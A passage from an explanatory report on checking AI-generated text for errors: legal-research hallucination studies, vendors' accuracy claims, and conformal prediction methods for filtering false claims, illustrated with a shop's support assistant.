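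A program can also compare each quotation with its source, character by character. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a court filing that cited a real case correctly but attributed to it a passage about lawyers' duties that the judgment does not contain. This comparison would catch that error, but it would miss a genuine quotation used misleadingly. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Westlaw's AI said a court had recognised users' "full intellectual property protection" for their creations in the game Second Life. The judgment contains those words, but the court was describing an announcement by the game's maker. Similarly, the shop's assistant could quote a returns policy accurately but choose the wrong policy.

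A program can confirm that a cited case exists by looking it up in a database. It also has to check that the name matches the reference, because a model may attach an invented name to a real case's reference. Even then, the case may not support the sentence that cites it. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

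Checking whether a source supports a claim takes judgement, so an automated check also has an error rate. Verma took genuine citations from court opinions and legal briefs and changed either the case or only the page number. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in the opinions, but it also flagged 35% of the valid citations. Support can also depend on the date and jurisdiction, as *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues. A model that compares only the sentence and the cited page may therefore miss the problem.

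Mathematical proofs allow the strongest check. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program verifies every step. If that program accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from the stated axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. A person still has to confirm that the theorem written in Lean means the same as the claim in ordinary language, because a missing condition can change the theorem. People can also use Lean to prove things about software. The shop could prove that its refund code never pays out more than the recorded price, but the recorded price could still be wrong.

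### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Legal research companies have come close to promising zero errors for open-ended text. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext wrote that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext, wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on its Westlaw database. Their tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

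Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three of these tools in spring 2024. They registered 202 questions in advance so that they could not choose questions to suit the results. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or time, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 rested on a false premise. They graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no citation for a correct claim.

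| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

With 202 questions, the hallucination rates have a margin of error of about five to seven points either way. Ask Practical Law AI often failed to give a complete answer, and about 45% of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

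The promise about linked citations covered little. For example, when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that a different judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense that the case existed, but a lawyer could easily take the phrase to cover the answer too. Even the narrow promise may sometimes have failed, since Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases from 2025.

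LexisNexis defended its wording. It explained in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that "linked" means the user can open the source, and that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation. It added that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, that the researchers had defined "hallucination" more broadly than it did, and that an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems.

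Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested only Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on practical guides and was the wrong tool for the questions. The researchers replied that the company had refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and Westlaw's hallucination rate was about twice that of Ask Practical Law AI. A company executive had said, in an interview that LawSites quotes, that retrieval reduced the Westlaw tool's hallucinations "to nearly zero". But the executive's examples were all made-up material, such as cases and statutes, whereas the study also counted citations to real sources that did not support the answer.

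In its reply to the updated study, Thomson Reuters said the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on hundreds of real research questions, which means that about one answer in ten was inaccurate. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the researchers had used types of questions that customers rarely ask, and pointed to a notice on the tool's homepage that it could "occasionally produce inaccuracies". The difference in questions may well explain part of the gap between the company's results and the study's, but the company did not define an accurate answer or give the exact sample size.

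Newer evaluations do not show how good these two companies' tools are now. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* reported results for three smaller companies' legal tools and ChatGPT on about 200 research questions. On the questions they answered, the legal tools were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. All four did better than lawyers working without AI. Westlaw and Lexis were not in the comparison, and participants could withdraw before publication.

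*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) did test both companies' tools, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" too often, and Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions in the answer key. STARA, which some of the researchers helped develop, scored 83%. When the researchers found that the key omitted some laws, they raised STARA's score to 92% but did not recheck the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so the commercial tools' scores may be too low.

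## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a piece of text?

Most faults in a reply take judgement to spot, so no program can block them all, but a deployer can still limit how often they reach customers. One way is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. It works with any model, but its basic form produces a set of possible answers, such as a shortlist or a range of numbers, instead of a single reply.

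### Choosing from a list

Suppose the shop's software has to send each customer message to one of eight departments. A model gives each department a probability, but nobody knows how far to trust these numbers. The shop wants a shortlist that includes the right department at least 90% of the time, so the error probability it will accept, *α*, is 0.1. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version of the method, *split conformal prediction*. For the shop, it has four steps:

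1. Collect a *calibration set* of *n* checked examples that the model did not see in training. The shop picks 99 messages at random, and staff record the right department for each.
2. Give each example a score that is high when the model did badly. Here the score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right department.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 messages, this is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.8.
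4. For a new message, shortlist every department whose score would be 0.8 or less, which means every department with a probability of at least 20%.

The shortlist includes the right department whenever the new message's own score is no higher than the cut-off. The proof that this happens at least 90% of the time rests on *exchangeability*, the assumption that new cases and calibration cases could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. If that holds and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 scores. It is therefore no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score with a probability of 90/100. For any *n* and *α*:

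P(new score ≤ cut-off) = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ / (*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − *α*

Rounding up adds less than 1/(*n* + 1) to the probability, so the method is not much more cautious than it needs to be.

The guarantee holds under exchangeability even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces longer shortlists. If its probabilities are pure noise, each shortlist has to include enough random departments to contain the right one 90% of the time. A shortlist of seven departments out of eight is of little use.

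If the calibration set is too small, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so there is no cut-off to use. The shop needs at least 9 checked examples for an *α* of 10%, 99 for 1% and 99,999 for 1 in 100,000.

### Sampling until one reply is good enough

A shortlist is impractical for free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, a model can write about 10²³⁵ different 50-piece replies, and no computer could score them all. Even if one could, the list of plausible replies would be far too long to read. Guaranteeing each word separately doesn't help, because a sentence of individually plausible words can still be false.

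*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the list by sampling replies from the model one at a time. The method discards replies whose estimated quality is too low or that are too similar to one already on the list, and it stops when the list as a whole scores high enough. Calibration on checked examples sets the three thresholds. If each reply independently had a 30% chance of being acceptable, seven replies would be enough to include an acceptable one at least 90% of the time. But real replies to the same question tend to share mistakes, so the method relies on calibration instead of this calculation to decide when to stop.

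The guarantee has two parts, an error tolerance *ε* and an allowance *δ* for an unlucky calibration set. With *ε* at 10% and *δ* at 5%, at least 95% of calibration sets will give thresholds under which at least 90% of new lists contain an acceptable reply. To find such thresholds, the method tries many combinations and tests whether each one's failure rate could be above 10%. For a single combination and 100 calibration questions, the test allows at most four failures, because a true failure rate of 10% would produce four or fewer only 2.4% of the time. The method must also account for the number of combinations it tests, and if none passes, it gives no list.

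Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with a different model for each and at most 20 samples per question. The failure rate, averaged over 100 trials, never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, using the model's own probabilities to decide when to stop sampling gave lists that were, on average, less than half as long as those from taking a fixed number of samples.

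These results depend on what counts as acceptable. For the X-rays, a program checked whether a generated report matched the radiologist's report on 14 conditions. The 14 labels do not distinguish left from right, so the program passed one report that, according to the researchers, placed scarring in the wrong lung. For the news summaries, a summary passed if it shared enough words with one written by a person. In one example, the method returned eight summaries and only the last passed, although its content was almost identical to the first's.

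A support agent choosing between drafts could use such a list, but a customer could not, because the guarantee does not identify which reply is acceptable.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to give the user one reply instead of a list. They treat a statement as covering every more specific statement that implies it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky", while "Lincoln was born in the United States" covers both of those and many more. A reply is correct if the truth is among the statements it covers, so making a reply vaguer has the same effect as lengthening a list. The simplest way to make it vaguer is to delete claims. An empty reply cannot be false, so there is always a safe cut-off for deciding which claims to delete.

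In their system, GPT-4 writes a reply and splits it into claims. Each claim gets a confidence score, the system deletes claims with low scores, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new reply. One way to score a claim is to ask GPT-4 how confident it is. Another is to have it write five more replies to the same question and count how many support the claim. The second method relies on a model's tendency to change invented details from one attempt to the next.

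Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on the first 50 questions from each of three collections. They checked every claim themselves, because they had found extensive errors in labels that earlier researchers had collected from crowd workers. They counted claims that they could not verify as false. With the score based on repeated replies, the approximate results were these:

| Questions | Replies without a false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
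|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Google searches (Natural Questions) | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

The biographies improved most but also lost the most text, and some of the deleted claims were true. With only 50 questions, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. To test the guarantee, the researchers randomly split each set of 50 into 25 calibration and 25 test questions 1,000 times. The share of replies without a false claim was close to the target on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 points across splits. Part of that variation comes from measuring the result on only 25 replies.

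In one of their examples, GPT-4's answer about "John Estes" listed four people of that name and included a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered version describes only a blues guitarist. Every remaining statement is true, but a user who wanted the American football player no longer learns that there is more than one John Estes. In another example, a mathematics problem, the filter removed a wrong step and left a correct but unfinished calculation.

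The guarantee also assumes that joining the remaining claims into text neither adds nor removes any. Mohri and Hashimoto instruct GPT-4 to use only the claims it is given, but an instruction cannot ensure this. A deployer could instead show the claims as a list, or have people check the rejoined text during calibration, which takes more work.

Researchers still build on both methods. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards replies whose claims score well instead of deleting claims afterwards. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) works on a version that removes a reasoning step if it depends on one already removed. *IntroConformal* (2026) applies claim filtering to image descriptions. In one of its examples, the filter deleted the true claim that there was a wine glass on the table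 because the claim scored 0.927, just below the cut-off of 0.940.

### A cut-off from 99 replies

Suppose the shop wants at least 90% of filtered replies to contain no false claim. It picks 99 replies at random from the October log. Software splits them into claims and gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1, and reviewers mark every claim true or false. This time the shop counts any claim that the help pages or order records do not support as false. Under this strict definition, 30 of the 99 replies contain at least one false claim.

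Each calibration reply contributes one number, the highest score among its false claims. A cut-off at or above that number removes all of the reply's false claims. The 69 replies without a false claim contribute 0. The shop sorts the 99 numbers and uses the 90th smallest, or tenth largest, as the cut-off. If the ten largest are 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.81, the cut-off is 0.81, and the assistant then keeps only claims that score higher. With this cut-off, nine of the 99 calibration replies would still contain a false claim.

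A customer then asks about returning opened headphones, and the assistant drafts a reply with four claims:

| Claim | Score | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can return opened headphones within 30 days. | 0.96 | Yes | Kept |
| The refund will arrive within two days. | 0.87 | No | Kept |
| A 10% restocking fee applies. | 0.77 | Yes | Deleted |
| Return postage is free. | 0.62 | No | Deleted |

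The filter removed one of the two false claims, but it also removed the restocking fee, which the customer needed to know about. The reply still counts as a failure because the false refund date remains. By the same ranking argument, a new reply fails this way at most 10% of the time, since its highest-scoring false claim would have to rank among the top 10 of 100.

If a shop's replies are already good, a filter set for a 90% promise does nothing. If only 2 of the 99 replies had contained a false claim, the other 97 would have contributed 0. The 90th smallest number would then be 0, and the filter would keep every claim with a score above 0. The 90% promise would also be much weaker than the shop's own measurement, which found no false claims in 98% of replies. To promise 99%, the shop would have to use the 99th smallest number, which is the highest score of any false claim in the calibration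 set. A single false claim with a high score could then make the filter delete most of what the assistant writes to every customer.

### What the shop can tell customers

A customer could take the result to mean that, on average, at least 90% of the assistant's filtered replies contain no false claim, provided new questions resemble the ones tested. If the assistant sends 100,000 replies a month, up to 10,000 of them may still contain a false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the guarantee can fail if the questions change.

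The 90% applies to whole replies. If each reply contains ten claims and each failed reply contains only one false claim, 99% of claims are true. But the shop should not advertise 99% as the guarantee, because the method does not limit how many false claims a failed reply contains.

The 90% is a *marginal guarantee*, which means it holds on average over all cases, not for each customer's question. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that is always right for a group making up 90% of people and always wrong for everyone else. If a tenth of the shop's questions are about faulty goods, every reply on that subject could contain a false claim without breaking the guarantee. The shop could calibrate separately for faulty goods, using a second set of checked replies on that subject alone, but no conformal method can guarantee 90% for every possible question without further assumptions.

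A reply with no false claims may still be useless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that the usual measure counts an empty reply as factual. An honest statement would therefore also give the share of replies that the filter leaves empty and the share of true claims that it deletes.

### The luck of one calibration set

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over questions. If 1,000 identical shops each checked their own 99 replies, they would get different cut-offs, and about 90% of the filtered replies from all the shops together would be clean. But any one shop uses a single cut-off for months, and its own percentage of clean replies could be higher or lower than that.

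The size of this variation is known exactly. When no scores are tied at the cut-off, the long-run share of clean replies for a given calibration set follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are *n* + 1 − *l* and *l*, where *l* is (*n* + 1)*α* rounded down. For the shop, they are 90 and 10, which gives:

average = 90/100 = 90%

standard deviation = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) ≈ 3.0 percentage points

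For 95% of calibration sets, the true share is between about 83% and 95%. At 83%, around 17,000 replies a month would contain a false claim, even though the shop had followed every step correctly. The true share is below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets, so the shop would be wrong to say "at least 90% of our replies are free of false claims" without adding "on average". Even then, most readers will not realise that the average includes calibration sets the shop never drew. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also distinguishes between the average share across calibration sets, which is all that the standard guarantee controls, and the lower tail of the distribution, which gives the probability of a bad calibration set.

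The shop can reduce the variation by checking more replies. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000, which typically puts the true share between 88% and 92%. Checking that many replies at five minutes each would take about 83 hours.

The shop can also choose a stricter cut-off from the same 99 replies. If it takes the 95th smallest number instead of the 90th, there is only a 2.5% chance that the true share of filtered replies with no false claim is below 90%. This raises the cut-off from 0.81 to 0.90. The filter would then remove the false refund date, which scored 0.87, from the headphones reply, leaving only the return deadline. The shop could say it is at least 95% confident that at least 90% of filtered replies contain no false claim, provided that the questions do not change. Quach and colleagues give this kind of two-part guarantee.

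### Limiting the cost of errors

So far, a reply with a trivial false claim has counted the same as one that costs a customer $200. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the guarantee from the probability of an error to the average of any *loss*, a number that measures how bad each outcome is. The loss must have a known maximum, *B*, and it must never rise as the filter becomes stricter. The method chooses the most lenient cut-off for which

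(total loss in the calibration set + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The extra *B* accounts for the worst possible outcome on the next case. If the loss is 1 for a reply with a false claim and 0 otherwise, this rule gives the same cut-off as before. With 99 replies and an *α* of 0.1, it allows nine failures, since (9 + 1)/100 = 0.1.

The researchers tested the method on a model that marks the pixels belonging to a gut polyp in medical images. They set a target of missing at most 10% of those pixels on average and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

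The shop could measure its loss in dollars. Suppose it pays customers for any harm from false claims, up to $200 per reply, and wants the average cost to stay below $0.50. With 99 calibration replies, the extra *B* alone adds $200/100, or $2, so no cut-off can meet the target even if the calibration replies cost nothing. The shop needs at least 399 replies for any cut-off to meet it. With 1,999, the extra *B* adds only $0.10, and the filtered calibration replies can cost about $0.40 each on average.

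The loss must never rise as the filter gets stricter, which rules out some natural choices. One is the share of a reply's remaining claims that are false. If one of four claims is false, deleting a true one raises that share from 25% to 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for a loss of this kind the average can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever target the deployer sets. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some such cases. The cost of omissions has the same problem, since a stricter filter leaves out more. The shop's $0.50 limit can therefore cover the cost when a customer relies on a false refund date, but not when the reply fails to mention the restocking fee.

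## Do conformal guarantees survive in a real product?

The mathematics behind conformal prediction is sound, but a guarantee can still mislead a product's customers if its assumptions do not hold for that product or if it does not cover what the customers need.

### Poor results on one topic

Suppose 90,000 of the shop's 100,000 monthly questions are routine and 10,000 concern faulty goods. The shop filters all replies with the same cut-off, and 90% of them contain no false claim, as promised. The results by topic could look like this:

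| Questions | Replies without a false claim | Replies with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Routine (90,000) | 94% | 5,400 |
| Faulty goods (10,000) | 54% | 4,600 |
| All (100,000) | 90% | 10,000 |

A customer with a broken kettle has almost a 50% chance of getting a reply that contains a false claim. This can happen if the model is overconfident about faulty goods, so that its false claims on that topic pass a confidence cut-off that was set mostly using routine questions.

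Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured differences of this kind in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. They had models write about eight kinds of subject and filtered the replies with the same cut-off for every subject, aiming for 80% of filtered replies to contain no false claim. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the figure was 88% for films but only 65% for artworks.

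Calibrating separately for each topic brought all eight topics to within one percentage point of 80%. But the shop would need enough checked replies on every topic, and topics overlap. For example, a question about a faulty sale item sent abroad belongs to three topics.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, replace the single cut-off with one that varies with features of the question and reply. They fit it by *quantile regression*, which estimates the level that a chosen share of scores, such as 90%, will fall below for given features. The fit includes the new question alongside the calibration examples and accounts for the values its unknown true score could take. If the features include a yes-or-no entry for each topic, the result is a *conditional guarantee*, which holds within every listed topic, even when topics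 overlap. To achieve this, the filter must be stricter on hard topics. On short biographies written by GPT-3.5, it kept more claims about people with popular Wikipedia pages than about obscure people.

Rubashevskii and colleagues' own method does not need a list of topics. It splits the checked examples into two parts. With the first, it trains a small neural network to predict from a question's wording how strict a cut-off the question needs. With the second, it divides each score by that prediction and then ranks the results in the usual way. The table shows how far each method's results were from the 80% target, in percentage points, averaged over the eight categories:

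| Method | Needs topic labels? | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everything | No | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Cut-off predicted from the question | No | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Separate cut-off for each topic | Yes | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cherian and colleagues | Yes | 1.6 | 2.1 |

With Cherian and colleagues' method, more than 80% of replies in every category were free of false claims, so it missed the 80% target only on the cautious side. The method that predicts cut-offs guarantees 80% overall however bad its predictions are, but its improvement within topics has been shown only in experiments. Its results for a single category also varied more between random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about 6 points for Gemma, compared with 4 for the single cut-off.

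*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies quantile regression to lists of sampled answers. Its method, Conditional Factuality Control, guarantees only that a list contains at least one right answer. On school mathematics problems with a 95% target, a single cut-off achieved 79.9% in the worst of five difficulty groups. The new method raised this to 88.5% and cut the average list from 4.7 answers to 2.4. It still missed 95% because the guarantee covers a smooth measure of difficulty, not each of the five groups. A simple baseline that kept one answer to every question did almost as well, with 86.5% in its worst group and 96.4% overall, and is better for a customer who wants one answer.

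### When the questions or the model change

All these methods still assume exchangeability. If a product recall raises the share of questions about faulty goods from 10% to 30%, the single cut-off in the first example gives 82% (0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 54%) instead of 90%. Separate cut-offs for each topic protect against this kind of change, because if each topic reaches 90%, so does any mix of them. They do not protect against changes within a topic, such as a new kind of fault, or against a new model.

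Chen and colleagues tested what happens when calibration and test data differ. They gave models a reference text with each question and filtered the answers. They calibrated the filter once with 50 examples from the model being tested and once with 50 that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected from GPT-4. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of replies without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large for mathematics. With Qwen3-4B, some scoring methods seemed to withstand the change, but they deleted far more true claims and did worse with Llama 3.2 3B. A deployer can't rely on another model's calibration set or assume that an old cut-off will work after a model update.

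In a second test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the claims in each answer with plausible falsehoods, using only falsehoods that a model judged it might have written itself. The share of replies without a false claim fell sharply as they added more falsehoods, and for mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%. This test is harsher than most changes a shop will see, because the researchers chose falsehoods that would fool a model.

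One response is to add similar falsehoods to the calibration set. When Chen and colleagues added them in the same proportion as in the test, the filter met its target again, but it left many more replies empty. When they added too few, the filter still missed its target, and a shop would not know the right proportion in advance.

Rubashevskii and colleagues cite another approach, which gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new question. This can help when the mix of questions changes, but not when customers ask something that nobody asked in October. The shop's safest option is to draw and check a new calibration set after every significant change. Checking 99 replies at five minutes each takes about eight hours, and the shop can't offer a guarantee until that is done.

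### When little is left of the reply

Rubashevskii and colleagues had to delete 81% to 90% of Mistral's claims, depending on the category, to reach their 80% target with a single cut-off. This removed 82% of the correct claims and left fewer than four in the average reply. Predicting the cut-off from the question redistributed the losses but did not change their total.

The filter deletes so much because confidence scores are poor at separating true claims from false ones. The best of six scores achieved 0.36 on a measure of how well it picked out Mistral's false claims, compared with 0.19 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. To catch the few false claims with high confidence scores, the filter must also delete most of the true ones.

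Better scores reduce the loss of claims. Cherian and colleagues trained a combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions with a 90% target, it kept 39% of claims, compared with 24% for a standard score. Chen and colleagues found that a scoring model does better when it can read the reference text. On biographies, a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim did as well as much larger general models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. The shop could use such a model to check claims against its help pages.

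A deployer can instead promise less. Cherian and colleagues' second method aims to keep at least 70% of each reply's claims and calculates a separate probability that the reply contains no unsupported claim. When GPT-3.5 was asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee left almost all of it intact. Among similar questions, about 63% of the replies labelled "63%" should be free of unsupported claims. Most patients would not find such a label reassuring, and it does not tell them which sentence to doubt. The shop could use the probabilities internally to decide which replies staff should read first.

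A guarantee about labels can be just as uninformative. In *Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, Nechita (2026) asked two models to rate more than 10,000 political claims on the six-point scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. At a 90% target, the sets of possible ratings typically included both true and false ones, so a reader could learn almost nothing from them. The sets became small enough to be useful when the models could read PolitiFact's article about the claim.

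Deleting claims can also break an argument, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* avoids this by choosing among whole replies. The model writes 20 drafts. A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1, assuming the earlier claims are true, and the draft's score is the product of its claim scores. The headphones reply from the previous section had claims scoring 0.96, 0.87, 0.77 and 0.62, so it scores about 0.40. A draft with only the return deadline and the restocking fee would score 0.96 × 0.77, or about 0.74. With a cut-off of 0.7, the assistant could send the shorter draft, and the customer would learn about the fee that the claim filter had deleted.

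Calibration sets the cut-off, and the assistant picks at random among the drafts that pass. It can also decline to answer, an option with a fixed weight *β*. If *k* of the 20 drafts pass, then:

probability of declining = *β* / (*β* + (1 − *β*) × *k*/20)

When *β* is 0.1, as in the researchers' experiments, the assistant declines 10% of the time if all 20 drafts pass, 53% of the time if two pass, and every time if none pass.

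The researchers compared this method with claim deletion on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, and both methods met their targets. In mathematics, deleting claims left a very large share of solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. Sampling whole replies left fewer incomplete, and the solutions it gave were complete more often as the target rose. The results for biographies were mixed. GPT-5.4, the judge, preferred the sampled biographies to the filtered ones, but gave sampling a lower average score when refusals were counted. The sampled biographies were also slightly less likely to be entirely true.

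That last result matters because a refusal or an empty reply counts as a success under these guarantees. Suppose the shop's assistant meets its 90% target but passes 30% of questions to staff because the filter left nothing to send. The failures, up to 10% of all questions, are then all among the 70% that the assistant answers, so up to one in seven of its replies to customers may contain a false claim.

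### Who decides what is false

Conformal methods depend on the true and false labels in the calibration set, and labellers disagree. In a test by Chen and colleagues, two graduate students labelled the same 200 claims from biographies and agreed on only 73% of them. GPT-5-nano, which labelled the claims in the experiments, agreed with each student about 77% of the time. Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare medical claims with reference answers, some of which a language model had written. The 63% for the shingles answer is therefore the probability that GPT-3.5 would label every claim as supported by the reference answer, not the probability that a doctor would judge every claim true.

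Labelling errors can weaken the guarantee or make the filter too strict. If reviewers miss a quarter of the filtered replies that contain a false claim, and never fault a correct one, a promised failure rate of at most 10% allows an actual rate of up to about 13%. If they mark true claims as false, the filter deletes more than it needs to. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with people's on 40 claims and found that most of GPT-4o's mistakes were true claims marked as false.

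Another problem with methods that produce lists of sampled answers is that no cut-off can put the right answer on the list if the model never writes it. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, calls a question *matchable* if at least one sampled answer matches the reference answer. The share of lists that contain the right answer therefore cannot exceed the share of matchable questions.

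Azizi tested this on 2,104 short questions, with 50 sampled answers to each and a target of 90%. For Qwen3-8B on the hard factual questions of SimpleQA, only 37% of test questions were matchable, and the same share of lists contained the right answer. Across all the questions, the matchable share rose only from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for the larger Qwen3-32B. Both models are small by current standards, so a deployer using a stronger one may find the limit much higher.

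A deployer could limit a 90% promise to questions that look matchable. Azizi trained a classifier to identify these questions from their text alone. Among the questions it selected, 74% of lists contained the right answer, compared with 65% overall. If a share *ρ* of the selected questions is not matchable, the percentage of lists containing the right answer must lie between 90% − *ρ* and 100% − *ρ*, so with *ρ* at 20% it can't exceed 80%. Azizi also tried adding "abstain" to the list, which counted as correct when no sampled answer matched. This raised the average to 92%, but it added the label to 46% of questions, and only 57% of those labels were justified.

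Many of the shop's questions have no single reference answer, so the only way to test a reply is to have a reviewer judge whether it is acceptable.

### A general framework

*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework that can use such judgements and includes claim deletion as a special case. The deployer supplies a rule for selecting from the model's outputs, a score for how acceptable each selection is, and a calibration set. The method then sets how cautious the rule is in the same way as conformal risk control, which limits the average loss from errors. Conformal risk control requires that more caution never makes any individual result worse, while Conf-Gen requires only that it doesn't make results worse on average.

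The score can come directly from people. In one experiment, ten people judged whether an AI-generated image copied one in the model's training data. The guarantee was that, on average, at least a chosen share of the judges would say it did not, so the guarantee clearly concerned people's opinions.

Two other experiments are closer to what a support assistant does. In one, a chatbot asks clarifying questions until a model rates the request as clear enough. That could help the customer who forgot to say that the headphones came from a clearance sale, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer once the request is clear. In the other, an agent repeats a web task, such as reserving a hotel, until its attempts are likely to include one that another model would judge successful. The shop could not issue refunds this way, because every attempt might move money.

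Conf-Gen still requires exchangeability and still allows a system to meet its target by abstaining. The researchers, who work at Layer 6 AI, a company laboratory in Toronto, have released software that other developers can use to calculate a cut-off, but the software does not amount to a promise about any product. In their plain-language summary for the ICML conference, the researchers write of "mathematical certainty" that outputs will have a chosen property with a desired probability, but they do not mention exchangeability. A deployer that repeated the summary to customers would promise more than the theorem supports.

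### Wording the guarantee

Suppose the shop filters claims with a separate cut-off for faulty goods, and chooses cut-offs strict enough to allow for an unlucky calibration set. The left column below contains a statement the shop could honestly publish, and the right column gives the reason for each part.

| Statement | Why customers need it |
|---|---|
| "We are 95% confident that at least 90% of our assistant's filtered replies contain no unsupported claim." | The calibration set may have been unlucky, and the 90% is a share of all replies, not the chance that a particular reply is right. |
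| "A claim is unsupported if our two reviewers could not find it in our help pages or order records." | A claim can match an outdated help page and still be wrong. |
| "The same is true of replies about faulty goods taken alone." | A good average can hide a bad topic. |
| "This applies to the model, settings and policies in use since 1 October 2026, while customers ask similar questions." | After a change, the guarantee may no longer hold. |
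| "We count the 30% of questions that the assistant passes to staff as successes. Up to one in seven of the replies it sends may contain an unsupported claim." | Customers read only the replies that the assistant sends. |
| "The filter also deletes about 40% of correct claims, so a reply may leave out something you need." | A reply without a false claim can still cause a customer to miss a fee or a deadline. |

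Few customers would read all of this in a chat window. If the shop has room for only one sentence there, it should say that up to one reply in seven may contain an unsupported claim, and link to the rest.

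## What do disclaimers say, and do users act on them?

Most chatbots have room for only a short warning, which rarely includes an error rate. In 2025 the line under ChatGPT's text box read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude and Gemini had similar lines asking users to double-check replies. Longer warnings appear in the terms of use, which few people read, and Google begins its own by acknowledging that it is "tempting to skip" them.

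### Four sets of consumer terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) attribute errors to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning" and make users responsible for checking output. Under Anthropic's stricter *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users should not rely on anything from Claude that they have not confirmed elsewhere. Google (2026) has one set of US terms for all its services, including Search and Maps, so its main clause on accuracy is not specific to AI. Microsoft (2025) has separate terms for the consumer version of its assistant, Copilot.

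| Company | Version | Warning about accuracy | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|---|
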